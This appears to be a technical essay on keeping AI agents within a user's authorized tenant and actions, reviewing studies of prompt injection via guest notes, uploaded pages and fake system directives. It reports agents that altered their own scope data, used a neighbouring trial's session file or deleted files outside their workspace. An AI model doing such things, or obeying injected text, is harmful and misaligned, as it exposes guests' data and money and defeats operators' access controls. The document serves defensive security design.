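A signed token prevents this kind of forgery, because the agent does not have the login service's private key. Baig and colleagues' production server uses one, and in their refusal tests it rejected a token whose contents they had widened without re-signing it. But a signature does not stop an agent from using someone else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment picked up the session file of a neighbouring trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. Credentials must therefore stay outside any file, environment variable or process that the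 agent's tools can read.

### Scope left in a pooled connection

Even when the runtime builds a correct policy context, the database can end up applying another user's. In one common design, the runtime stores the user's hotels in a variable attached to the database connection, and the database filters every query by that variable. Programs usually reuse connections from a pool because opening a new one is slow. If the manager's connection returns to the pool with her three hotels still set, a receptionist's request may reuse it and read data from all three. Every query is correct, and Baig and colleagues warn that nothing in the audit trail would show the leak.

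They avoid the problem by opening a new connection for each request. They had assumed that the added delay was negligible, then measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their measurements crossed a private network link, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to its database. They now suggest using a pool that resets the scope each time it hands out a connection, but they have not built one because a faulty reset would cause the leak they were trying to prevent.

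Opening the connection took about 512 of the 638 milliseconds, and setting the scope and a timeout took about 126. A connection pool would save most of the connection time, but it would still have to set the scope for every request.

A safer pool would clear the scope when a connection comes back and set it again before the next user's first query, discarding the connection if either step fails. The database should also return no rows when the scope is empty, so that a request that skips setting the scope gets no rows instead of the previous user's data.

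MySQL lets the application change the scope variable at any time, so injected SQL could change it too. Some other databases can make the value read-only for the life of the connection. This protects it better, but the pool must fully reset a connection before giving it to another user.

The same leak can occur in anything that outlives a request, such as a cached agent object or a global variable. Mastra, a TypeScript framework for building agents, avoids global state by passing a `RequestContext` object to agents, tools and workflow steps. Mastra's *Authentication and identity* tells developers to pass `RequestContext` explicitly when they start an agent outside the server's normal request path.

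### How three frameworks handle request metadata

Agent frameworks already provide places for verified identity, though they differ in how they keep callers out of them.

Developers who deploy agents on LangChain's LangSmith platform can write an authentication handler. The platform puts the handler's result under the key `langgraph_auth_user` in the configuration object that LangChain passes to every step of the agent. Authorization code should read the user from that key, not from a similarly named field elsewhere in the configuration. The platform fills in this key, so developers who run the open-source LangGraph library in their own server have to build the equivalent.

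IBM's watsonx Orchestrate accepts context variables from both a signed token and the API call that starts a run. IBM reserves the prefix `wxo_` for system variables and gives the token's value precedence when both sources use the same name. Precedence works as long as the token contains the variable. With s for the token's value and u for the caller's, the result is

c = s if s is present, and u otherwise,

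so the isolation property from the first section fails whenever s is missing. If one employee's token lacks a `role`, the caller's `role` has nothing to override it. IBM recommends different names for the two sources, which avoids the collision, provided that authorization code reads only the names meant for the token.

Mastra also gives the server's value precedence over the client's. A developer supplies a function, `mapUserToResourceId`, that maps the verified user to a resource ID, which determines whose conversations and memory a request may access. The server then ignores any conflicting ID from the client. According to Mastra's *Middleware*, if the function throws an error or returns an empty value, the server rejects the request before the route runs, even if the client supplied an ID.

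If the developer never supplies the function, the built-in routes take the resource ID from the request. Any authenticated user can then read and write conversations under any ID, and Mastra only logs a warning at startup. Authentication still works, so a test that only checks whether anonymous requests fail would miss the problem.

Mastra is stricter about a newer reserved key for scopes. Mastra's *Request context* explains that older server releases do not reserve this key and would pass a caller's value through to the agent. Agents therefore raise an error when they find such a server, instead of using the value. The server's ownership checks read only the resource and thread keys, so putting the user's identity in the scopes key alone does not enable those checks.

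`RequestContext` also holds ordinary application values, such as a `user-tier` that selects a model. A developer can define a schema that rejects missing or badly typed values, but a schema cannot verify who set them. If `user-tier` affects what a user may do, trusted server code has to set it on every request.

Mastra can also mix two people's data in one context. When a tool request arrives over MCP, the developer may map the connection's identity to a user, who replaces the user already in `RequestContext`, but the permissions, roles, resource and organization are still those of the person the server authenticated. An authorization function that reads the user from one source and the roles from the other could give a receptionist the manager's permissions. Mastra advises reading identity from one source consistently within each tool. The runtime can enforce this by requiring all the fields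 in a policy context to come from the same verified credential.

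## Taking the choice of account or tenant out of tool arguments

A correct policy context does not protect the manager's other hotels if a tool lets the model choose which hotel to read, even when the service checks that choice against her entitlement. Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorization. The service returns the rows of tenant t if t ∈ E(p), where E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p is entitled to, and otherwise refuses.

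The check relies on an assumption that programmers rarely write down: the calling program's code determines t, so an attacker must change that code or steal p's credential to influence it. An ordinary booking website comes close to meeting it. When the manager clicks on the Harbour, the site sends the Harbour's number, and nothing in a guest's email can change that. A model generates t from everything in its prompt, including the email, so the assumption fails. One successful injection can then reach

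Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

For a receptionist who works at one hotel, the union has one term, so a correctly checked parameter gives an attacker nothing extra. The manager's union has three terms, so an attacker who controls the parameter could choose among three hotels.

Quarkslab, a security company, built a mock medical assistant with a tool that took a `patient_id` and did not check it, so a patient could ask for someone else's records and get them. A line in the system prompt limiting the model to the logged-in patient stopped the direct request, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded web page still worked. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and newer models might well have resisted. Quarkslab suggests two fixes: compare the submitted ID with the session's user, or drop the parameter and read the user from the session. Either is enough for a patient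 who may see only one record. The two fixes give different results for the manager, because the comparison would accept any of her three hotels.

### The stochastic deputy

Baig and colleagues call a deputy stochastic when it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
- Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input can produce different choices.
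- Instructions and data reach it through one channel.

The third condition rules out teaching the deputy to check whose authority it is using, because an attacker's text can compete with what it was taught. The second rules out certifying the deputy by testing it. The remaining part of Hardy's remedy is to remove the deputy's excess authority, so that only one hotel is available to it.

The attack does not need randomness, although the name emphasizes it. A model that always gave the same output for the same prompt would still change its output when a guest's email changed the prompt. Setting a model to its most deterministic mode therefore doesn't make a tenant parameter safe.

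### The tool before and after

In the hotel group's assistant, the change looks like this:

```
# Before: the model names the hotel
get_reservations(hotel_id, limit):
    refuse if hotel_id is not in policy.hotels    # accepts all three
    return rows where hotel = hotel_id

# After: the runtime supplies the hotel
get_reservations(limit):
    return rows where hotel = policy.hotel        # the Harbour
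```

In the second version, the tool description the model receives has no `hotel_id` field. A faulty or hostile client could still send one, so the server also has to handle unexpected arguments. Baig and colleagues' test server refuses such a call, which gives the operator something to investigate.

Other arguments can select a hotel indirectly. A booking number may be unique across the whole group, so `issue_refund(4471)` can reach an Airport booking without naming the Airport. The tool has to look up the booking by both its number and the current hotel, and return nothing if no booking matches both. Free-form filters carry a similar risk. In SQL, `hotel = H AND a OR b` means `(hotel = H AND a) OR b`, so the query returns any row that satisfies `b`, whichever hotel it belongs to. Baig and colleagues put the supplied filter in parentheses and join it to the hotel condition with AND. They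 tried four hostile filters against live data, and each query returned only the permitted tenant's rows.

Removing the parameter protects the manager's other hotels only if something outside the model has already limited her session to one hotel. The formal goal in *The Stochastic Deputy* is weaker. It requires only that a session stay within E(p), and the "before" tool already meets it. The paper's security argument also sets the scope equal to E(p), so a tool without the parameter could return rows from all three hotels in one call.

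For agents that must work in several tenants, Baig and colleagues suggest first calling a tool that lists the permitted tenants, with the server checking the selection. If the model makes that selection, an injected instruction can have it select the Airport hotel and read its bookings, so over a session the agent can again reach every permitted tenant. The manager should choose the hotel herself, on a screen the agent cannot operate.

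### Arguments that the model never sees

Several frameworks let a developer declare an argument that the tool receives but the model does not see. *Dependency Injection* describes how this works in FastMCP, the Python library that Baig and colleagues used for their server. A parameter whose default value is a dependency does not appear in the tool's schema, and the library fills it in when the tool runs. `TokenClaim()` reads one claim, such as a tenant identifier, from the user's verified token and raises an error if it is missing. If a client sends an argument with the same name, FastMCP removes it before filling in the real value. Because the manager's token lists all three hotels, the hotel group would instead use `Depends()` with a function that reads her chosen hotel from the session store.

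Developers can do the same in LangChain by marking an argument with *InjectedToolArg* or by adding a `ToolRuntime` parameter, which gives the tool access to the conversation state and other data. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a server that offers database queries as tools, lets a developer bind a parameter to the user's identity token. The server then replaces the parameter's value with a field from the token, as Google's *AuthServices* describes. The example in Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* binds a tenant identifier this way. The web library TanStack passes a user ID, a tenant or a database client to tools through an object that stays out of the prompt, according to its *Runtime Context*.

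Hiding a value from the model does not make it trustworthy. FastMCP can inject the request's HTTP headers as well as token claims, and the caller may have written those headers. Since version 4.0.0, a dependency function can also read the tool's ordinary arguments through `CallArgument()`. A client cannot overwrite the injected value directly, but if the function computes the hotel from a model-supplied argument, the model's output still determines the hotel. The least-trusted-writer rule applies to the function's inputs as well as to its result.

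LangChain's `ToolRuntime` exposes state that includes the message history, which contains other people's text, and tools can update that state during a run. Its separate `context` object holds whatever the invoking program passed in. The authenticated user comes from `serverInfo`, which LangChain fills in only on its own Agent Server. Elsewhere `serverInfo` is null, and a tool that reads the hotel from it should stop with an error.

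OpenAI's Agents SDK passes a local context object to every tool and never sends it to the model. But according to *Context management* in OpenAI's documentation, code can write to this object as well as read it. If one tool stores a hotel code from a guest's email there, and another uses it to filter a query, the guest has chosen which hotel's records the query returns, even though the model never sees the field. A developer can prevent this by keeping the policy context in a read-only object and giving tools a separate place for working data.

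### Binding the scope below the tool

The "after" tool is still safe only if its last line filters by tenant. With n tools and m tables that hold tenant data, programmers have up to n × m places to forget the filter, and a query without it returns other tenants' rows without raising an error. Baig and colleagues therefore apply the filter in a layer below the tools. They describe three ways to do this, which differ mainly in what happens when code bypasses the intended route.

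| Method | Where the filter is | What a query that avoids the route gets |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security | A policy that the database applies to the table itself | Only the rows that the policy allows |
| Views | Stored queries that include the filter; the application's account cannot read the tables behind them | A permission error |
| Query builder | One application module that writes every query | Every tenant's rows |

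MySQL lacks the built-in row-level security of PostgreSQL and SQL Server, so Baig and colleagues designed a set of views for it. Each view reads its table with the privileges of the view's creator and returns only the rows in the session's scope. The application's account can query the views but not the tables, so a tool that queries a table directly gets an error.

The query builder needs no change to the database. Baig and colleagues' database connection accepts only a `Query` object, and only the builder, which requires an entitlement and always adds the filter, can make one. A developer who passes a string of SQL gets a `TypeError` on the first run. This protects against developers forgetting the filter, but the application's account can still read every table, so code that opens its own connection bypasses the filter. An automated analysis of the server's source found no tool that did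 so. That result holds for the version they analysed, so the operator would have to repeat the analysis with each release.

The measured production system uses the query builder, the weakest of the three methods. Baig and colleagues tested the views only on a local copy of the database, because installing them in production needed approval for a database change. In that test, the views blocked direct table access. The researchers' software has no default method and will not start until the operator specifies one.

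**Joined tables.** A filter on one table does not restrict another table that the query joins to it. Consider a query that lists bookings with their guests:

```
FROM reservations r
LEFT JOIN customer c ON c.id = r.customer_id
WHERE r.hotel = policy.hotel
```

The filter applies to bookings but not to the guest records they point to. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record that another hotel had created. About two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The worst relationship crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record they inspected had a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so the size of the leak is hard to guess without measuring it.

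Their builder requires developers to declare each join instead of writing it as text. It rejects tables outside an approved list and adds the condition `c.hotel = r.hotel`. This condition stops the leak, but it also hides a guest's details from the hotel expecting that guest whenever another hotel created the record. At the highest crossing rate, that would affect about one row in six. An operator with a shared guest registry therefore has to decide which details hotels may share and put those in a separate table or view with its own rule.

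The builder also depends on an accurate description of the database. Before the team started testing that description against the live schema, three entries were wrong, and one made the builder return deleted rows as though they were current.

**SQL written by the model.** Some agents write whole queries, which leaves no tenant argument to remove. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a feature of its AlloyDB database for this case. Adapted to the hotel group, a view would look like this:

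```
CREATE VIEW current_reservations WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, guest, arrival FROM reservations
WHERE hotel = $@current_hotel;
```

The application submits the model's query and the value of `current_hotel` separately, and the database uses that value throughout the query. The `security_barrier` option prevents functions in the model's query from receiving row values before the view has filtered them. In Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views*, the application's account gets a permission error if it tries to read the base table. Parameterized secure views are also available in Cloud SQL, and Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* lists prompt injection among the risks they reduce.

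The runtime has to supply the separate value. If the model supplies both the query and the hotel, the view will filter correctly for whichever hotel an attacker chooses. For AlloyDB's natural-language tool, Google strongly recommends parameters that the model cannot see, including ones bound to the user's token.

Oracle's MCP server copies identity details from the user's token into the database session, where SQL code can read them. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes row filtering as something developers can build with these values, so connecting the server does not filter rows by itself.

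### What the ablation found

Baig and colleagues tested the effect of a `hotel_id` parameter in 373 trials. Each agent had a hotel task and access to a tool server, and only the server held the database credentials. The user was allowed to access three hotels' data and was working in one of the hotels. The trials compared a correctly checked `hotel_id` parameter, no such parameter, and the parameter plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

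Agents received one of four kinds of request: an ordinary task, a plausible request for a second hotel's figures for comparison, an injection written to look like a privileged system directive, or an injection placed in a guest note that a tool returned. Baig and colleagues counted a leak whenever a tool result included another hotel's rows. They checked this in the server's log rather than relying on the agent's account.

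The eight model configurations came from five providers. With the checked parameter, the numbers of leaks were:

| Model | Plausible request | False system directive | Instruction in guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
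| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials with the plausible request, and the server returned it all 26 times. The user was entitled to that data and the check was correct, so this result confirms that the server worked as designed. It does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

Calling these 26 cases leaks is also debatable. The user made the request in her own message, and she was allowed to see the figures. Baig and colleagues chose an ordinary business request because nothing in its wording shows whether the comparison is legitimate. Their results support the narrower point that when the tool has a hotel parameter, only the model's judgement keeps the session in one hotel.

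That judgement varied with the model and the form of the request. Claude Opus 5 resisted all 26 injections and granted all 18 plausible requests. GPT-5.4-mini followed every false directive and none of the guest notes. An operator who tested one model against one kind of attack would learn little about other combinations of model and attack, and switching models could change the outcome even if the operator's code stayed the same.

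Without the parameter, agents could not name another hotel in a tool call. In 12 of 56 trials, they still got another hotel's rows by altering their scope data, as the previous section described. Removing the parameter therefore protects other hotels only if the scope data is also secured, cryptographically or by equivalent means.

Baig and colleagues first suspected that shell access explained why some agents altered their scope and others did not. They then ran Claude Opus 5 without the parameter in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without, and found no leaks in either group. An agent can change its scope only if it has write access to it, but whether it uses that access depends on the model, and the operator can control only the access.

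### Why the prompt rule's zero is different

Baig and colleagues recorded no leaks in 33 trials of the plausible request with the standing instruction in place, and 12 leaks in 56 trials with the parameter removed. This difference doesn't show that the instruction works better, because the two groups used different models. All 12 leaks came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, neither of which received the instruction. Among the models in both groups, there were no leaks in 28 trials without the parameter or in 33 with the instruction.

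The instruction reduced Claude Opus 5's leaks from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. The other 15 trials are no evidence of its effect, because the GPT-5.6 models had refused the same request without it.

For n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval that Baig and colleagues use for the failure rate is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 33 trials this is about 10%. A thousand trials without a failure would lower it to 0.38%, which still allows 38 failures in 10,000 requests. The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will look for requests that don't.

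When the tool has no hotel parameter, the absence of calls naming another hotel is a guarantee rather than an estimate of this kind. The server has no code that reads a hotel from the call, which a reviewer can confirm from the tool's definition. The guarantee covers only this route, as the 12 escapes show, but it still holds if the operator changes models or an attacker finds better wording.

*The Stochastic Deputy* has four authors, three of whom work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system. Its data and code are available only on request. All the database measurements come from that one hotel system, and the small open-weight models had only four trials each. These limits matter much more for the percentages than for the argument about the interface, which a developer can check on any tool server.

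### The costs

The most obvious drawback is that the restriction blocks some legitimate work. The manager may want to compare occupancy at her three hotels, which an assistant restricted to the Harbour can't do. She could widen the session for that task by first selecting all three on the booking site, but that would expose all three to any injected text the assistant reads during the task. The operator could instead provide a reporting tool that covers every hotel she has access to but returns only totals. An attacker might still trigger that tool, but would get occupancy figures and not guest lists.

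Rows with no recorded tenant are another problem. In one busy table that Baig and colleagues examined, more than three quarters of the rows had none, so every query filtered by tenant left them out. The filter fails closed, but a manager who asks for a total gets a number that is too low, with no sign that rows are missing.

Filtering by several tenants can also be slow. Row-level security usually compares a column with one value, which the database can look up directly in an index, a sorted structure. A natural way to filter by a list of tenants is to pass the column to a function that checks whether the list contains it, but MySQL then has to run that function on every entry in the index.

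On a large table with a scope of three tenants, a filter using MySQL's `JSON_CONTAINS` function took 5,781 milliseconds. Turning the list of tenants into a small temporary table and joining to it took 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster, because the database could look up each tenant in the index. Writing the tenant numbers directly into the query took 81 milliseconds, but a fixed view cannot do that. The join did not help on about a fifth of the approved tables, which had no index on the tenant column.

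The production query builder took 452 milliseconds for a comparable three-tenant query, compared with 65 milliseconds for the tenant filter alone. Most of the difference came from excluding deleted rows, because no index combined the tenant with the deletion date. The builder took about 1.1 seconds with 10 tenants but 10 seconds with 15, when MySQL switched to a different index. The views had no such jump and took 1.5 seconds with 20 tenants. Baig and colleagues think a combined index would fix both problems, but they could not add one to the read-only copy they were measuring.

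A scope of one hotel does not guarantee a fast query either. The builder took 1,378 milliseconds with one tenant and 339 with two, again because MySQL chose a different plan. The views took 186 milliseconds with one tenant. An operator therefore has to test the exact queries the builder produces, at the scope sizes real users have.

The strength of the protection also depends on the database. Even with views, MySQL leaves the scope in a variable that injected SQL could change, as the previous section described. Baig and colleagues' SQL Server design makes that scope read-only for the life of the connection. On PostgreSQL, the operator should check whether a query can reset the setting that the row-level policy reads, especially if the model writes the SQL.

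## Checking each tool call before it runs

A developer can remove the hotel from the arguments the model supplies to a refund call, but the model still has to supply others. The manager wrote "refund the deposit on the cancelled booking", so the assistant must find the booking, work out the amount and choose the account to pay. An attacker whose text reaches the prompt can influence all three values, even when the hotel is fixed as the Harbour. The runtime therefore has to check these values.

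Mellafe Zuvic uses the example of a call that changes the account into which a business receives its money. The business's own account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. After reading an attacker's text, the model proposes `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`. Three kinds of check can apply to this call:

| Check | What it decides | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | Whether the agent may use `update_payout_account` at all | Passes, because the agent's job includes updating accounts |
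| Schema validation | Whether `account` has the right type and format | Passes, because the attacker's account number is well formed |
| Per-call authorization | Whether this principal may set the payout account to this value | Fails, because the operator never approved that account |

Capability gating is still useful. An assistant that only answers guest mail does not need a payout tool, and without one no email can make it change the account. Services can also gate access. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that the payment company rejects requests that a key lacks permission to make. But permission to create refunds does not determine whether a particular refund should go to a particular account.

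### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of fixed versions of the public source code for three projects: LangChain and its companion library LangGraph; LlamaIndex, another framework for building agents; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe. In each, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a deterministic check that examines the actual argument values before the tool runs and denies the call if anything fails. All three had capability gating, but none had this check by default.

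In LangChain, the dispatcher looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value cannot reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the model's arguments. If no tool has that name, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and relies on the API key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplied.

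Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live service or claim a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. The frameworks leave the check to the agent's developer, and an agent is exposed only if the developer gives it tools with side effects and adds no check.

LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes middleware that can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but developers still have to add the middleware and list the tools it covers. Tools missing from the list run without review. Since version 1.3.3, developers can supply a `when` function that examines the arguments. If it returns true, the call waits for a person, and if it returns false, the call runs. Neither result denies the call automatically. LangChain plans to make a newer mode, which pauses separately for each call, the default in its next major release, but developers will still have to add the middleware themselves.

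As of late June 2026, LlamaIndex also left confirmation to the author of each tool, according to LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*.

Stripe now has stronger defaults on its own servers. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists refunds, currency conversions and outgoing payments among the actions a person may have to confirm when an agent uses their login. For agents with their own keys, Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules that hold refunds, payouts, subscription cancellations and several other actions for review, though the account's owner can edit or delete these rules. From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server will reject API keys that lack the agent tag.

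Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's remote server, so these controls may already have existed in June. Their coverage depends on how the agent connects. Stripe applies a default rule to subscription cancellations made with an agent's key, but does not mark them for confirmation when the agent uses a person's login. An operator should therefore test each sensitive action through the connection the agent will use.

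### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's program for adding the missing check. It compares each proposed call with a policy that the operator wrote, and no model takes part in the decision. The stages run in this order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. (This is a narrower use of the word than the session's scope.) `update_payout_account` passes, but a misspelled tool name would fail.
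2. Authorization: each argument with a list of allowed values must match an entry. The payout call fails here because the list contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number from zero up to the operator's limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the runtime must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request instead of paying twice.
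5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it passed every earlier stage, and treats any error as a denial.

An early version had a flaw in the third stage. NaN, short for "not a number", is a value that computers use for undefined arithmetic results, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. The difference is easy to see in code:

```
deny if amount > ceiling                                   # NaN passes
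deny unless is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling   # NaN fails
```

The upper line allows the call because no condition for denying it is met. The lower line requires evidence that the amount is acceptable, which is the safer way to write any authorization rule.

The published algorithm leaves several gaps for the operator to close. It checks an argument against a list only if the policy has one for it, so an argument the operator forgot would pass, although a forgotten tool would be blocked. It uses the request's context only to find the idempotency key, so a receptionist and a manager would face the same limits unless the runtime chose a policy for each principal. It also checks each argument separately, which would let through a valid booking paired with another guest's valid account. Because the ceiling applies to each call, an attacker could avoid it by splitting a refund of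 1,800 euros into ten of 180.

A check written for the hotel group could cover these cases by comparing the call with the operator's records:

```
authorize_refund(policy, call):
    booking = find_booking(call.booking, policy.hotel)
    refuse unless booking exists and booking.cancelled
    refuse unless call.account == booking.paying_account
    refuse unless is_finite(call.amount) and call.amount > 0
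    refuse unless call.amount <= booking.paid - booking.refunded
    refuse unless call.amount + refunded_today(policy.user) <= policy.daily_limit
```

Only one account can pass this check, so the developer could also remove the account parameter. The check and the payment need to share a lock or database transaction. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds could both pass the check before either is counted toward the daily limit. Only trusted sources should be able to change the records. If the assistant has another tool that edits `paying_account`, an attacker can get the assistant to change the record before requesting the refund.

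### How well ScopeGate did

Mellafe Zuvic sent the same payout call through LangChain's normal route and through ScopeGate. LangChain ran it and changed the account in a mock payment system, while ScopeGate denied it at the authorization stage. Three further tests measured how often ScopeGate made mistakes:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 fixed attacks, including altered account names, wrong data types and unusual amounts | ScopeGate allowed none |
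| 40 rounds in which the model GLM-5.2 attacked and received the reason for each denial | ScopeGate allowed none of 29 unauthorized attempts; the other rounds produced 9 malformed attempts and 2 harmless calls |
| 10 legitimate calls from two inexpensive models | ScopeGate denied none |

The results show that the program enforces its lists correctly against these attacks, but they give little evidence of how often a real operator's lists would be wrong or incomplete. One person wrote both the program and the fixed attacks, and no real money moved. None of the ten legitimate calls was denied, but by the interval formula from the previous section, the false-denial rate could still be as high as 28%.

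ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside the application. Wherever it runs, the operator still has to make sure that no tool call can bypass it.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

Checking a shell command is harder than comparing an account number with a list, because many different commands can delete the same file. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) studies a design for agents that run commands and change files. The design divides the work among a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that evaluates them, an executor that runs the approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the log. The gate can allow an action, deny it, or send it to a person for approval.

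The planner can submit an action as a structured intent, a record that names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths and typed arguments. The gate can then judge the action without interpreting shell syntax, which makes the check easier to write. However, a version that accepted only structured intents still permitted 22.2% of the 18 attacks that could be expressed in that form.

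An approval in Jing's design is valid once and only for the exact bytes that the gate examined. The gate stores a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The executor recomputes the digest before running the file. In an early version, the gate checked the digest of the intent but not of the file, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run the replacement. In a test of seven such substitutions, two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none ran. Another early version let an agent reuse an approval, which Jing discovered only by replaying one.

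The same method works for a refund:

```
approve(call):
    store(id, digest(call.tool, call.arguments, policy.user, policy.hotel), expiry)

execute(call, id):
    refuse if id has expired
    refuse unless the digest of this call equals the stored digest
    refuse unless mark_used(id) succeeds      # can succeed only once
    run(call)
```

The digest has to cover everything that determines the call's effect. If the call names "recipient 12" and someone changes that recipient's bank details after the approval, the call's bytes stay the same but the money goes to a different account. The digest should therefore include the bank details.

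Jing tested eight configurations on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. The main attack-success figures cover the 117 disguised commands that could actually run:

| Configuration | Disguised commands permitted |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
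| Gate that examines command text | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check of the file's bytes before execution | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The byte check has no effect in this table because disguising a command doesn't involve changing a file after approval. Among the 31 attacks on approvals, however, the byte check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The last large drop in the table comes from the sandbox, which limits the files a program can change regardless of what the gate decides. An operator who copied the gate but not the sandbox would probably see a result closer to 30.8%.

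The 7.7% is also partly a prediction, since Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour for the full set of cases. When Jing ran 94 of the commands in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect. The rates nearly match, but the model had not predicted success for any of those five commands. In one case the agent deleted a file outside its workspace, on another disk volume, without any warning.

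The deployed configuration denied 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. All six denials came from the sandbox, whose writable area was smaller than the area the gate allowed. The operator could therefore reduce false denials by making the two areas match, without loosening the gate's rules. As with ScopeGate, only one author has tested the system, in this case on one Windows machine.

### What the call alone does not reveal

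The refund call contains a booking number, an amount and an account. It doesn't show whether the guest cancelled, who owns the account or how much the assistant has already refunded today. The runtime can look up those facts, as the hotel check does. But the account number itself doesn't show whether it came from the manager or from a stranger's email, so the runtime also needs a record of where the data came from.

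In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) found similar limits after moving the command gate to Linux. The gate judges each statement in a sequence separately, so it does not use a variable set in one statement to interpret the next. If a command names a program without its path, the gate cannot tell which file will run, because that depends on the computer's settings. Its rules concern files, so a network request can send data out without naming any path for the gate to judge.

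Within those limits, the gate worked well in Jing's tests of 65 scripts. Without the gate, 25 of the scripts had harmful effects that the policy should have prevented. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. The executor had to give the gate the text of each script, because a command such as `bash payload.sh` contains only the file name.

Jing also found an error much like the NaN flaw. When the gate's parser failed on a broken command, it returned an empty list of arguments. The empty list contained no forbidden target, so the gate allowed the command. The repaired gate refuses the command when parsing fails.

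### Tasks that no list can anticipate

One objection to allowlists is that they suit a business with a few known bank accounts but not an assistant with open-ended work. If the manager asks the assistant to find a plumber and request a quote, nobody can list the plumber's address in advance. ScopeGate's tests do not resolve this objection, because a legitimate call passes only if its restricted values are already on the lists.

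The operator can write some rules in terms of relationships, so that nobody has to list every allowed address or account beforehand. For example, a reply may go only to the address that sent the message, and a refund only to the account that paid. The operator can also leave searching and drafting mostly unrestricted and apply strict rules when the assistant sends something. Letting the model add each new contact, such as a plumber, to the allowlist would break the rule that no part of the policy may come from model output.

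A gate can confirm that a reply goes to the right guest and still miss private information in its text. These rules are weakest for agents that run arbitrary commands, where Jing's rules without a sandbox still permitted nearly a third of the disguised attacks. For those agents, the operator should rely more on limiting what the agent can reach. A person may have to decide cases such as unlisted recipients.

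### What human approval adds

A human reviewer can use information that is not in the system. The manager may know that the guest phoned to say the original card had been closed, which would justify a refund to a new account. Approval works best for tool calls like this, which satisfy the fixed limits but contain a value that no rule covers. If reviewers can also waive the limits, an attacker only has to persuade a reviewer.

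Telling the model to ask for approval does not achieve the same thing. Jing gave three models that instruction and counted 78.1% of dangerous operations as permitted, including those where the model did ask, on the assumption that the same agent could answer for itself. The Linux study counted the two outcomes separately, using 99 commands that should have been refused. Models behind a third-party service chose to run between 4.0% and 52.5% of them immediately, depending on the model, and either chose to run or asked about 81.8% to 98.0%. Jing could not confirm which models the service used. Whether the commands the models asked about would run depends on who answers the request.

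Approval becomes less useful when there are too many requests for it. All eight harmless scripts in the Linux study triggered a request, so holding each script until someone answered would have stopped every one. The 532 requests across the test set all came from comments and wrapper text, not from real actions. Removing the wrapper text before the check solved the problem. Jing did not study how people respond to such requests, but a manager who sees hundreds of pointless ones will probably stop reading them carefully.

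The same email can also deceive the model and the reviewer. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, two inexpensive models each proposed the attacker's payout in all ten trials when the text looked like a routine update from a finance department. An employee might believe it too. The approval screen should therefore show facts from the operator's records, such as "This is not the account that paid the deposit", instead of the model's reason for the refund.

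The runtime must also verify who approved the action. In LlamaIndex's example, a tool waits for an answer labelled with the user name "Laurie", but the code that collects the answer copies that name from the tool's own request, so anyone at the keyboard can answer as Laurie. In a shared system, that label is caller metadata, and the runtime should take the reviewer's identity from an authenticated session. LlamaIndex also mentions that another agent could supply the answer, in which case no human has checked the action.

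Mistakes can also occur between the decision and the execution. After a person approves an action, Stripe gives the agent an approval token, and the person tells the agent to try again. An operator should test whether the retry succeeds with a different amount or recipient. Approval requests that go unanswered also need a safe outcome. Stripe's expire after 24 hours, and Jing's gate denies them.

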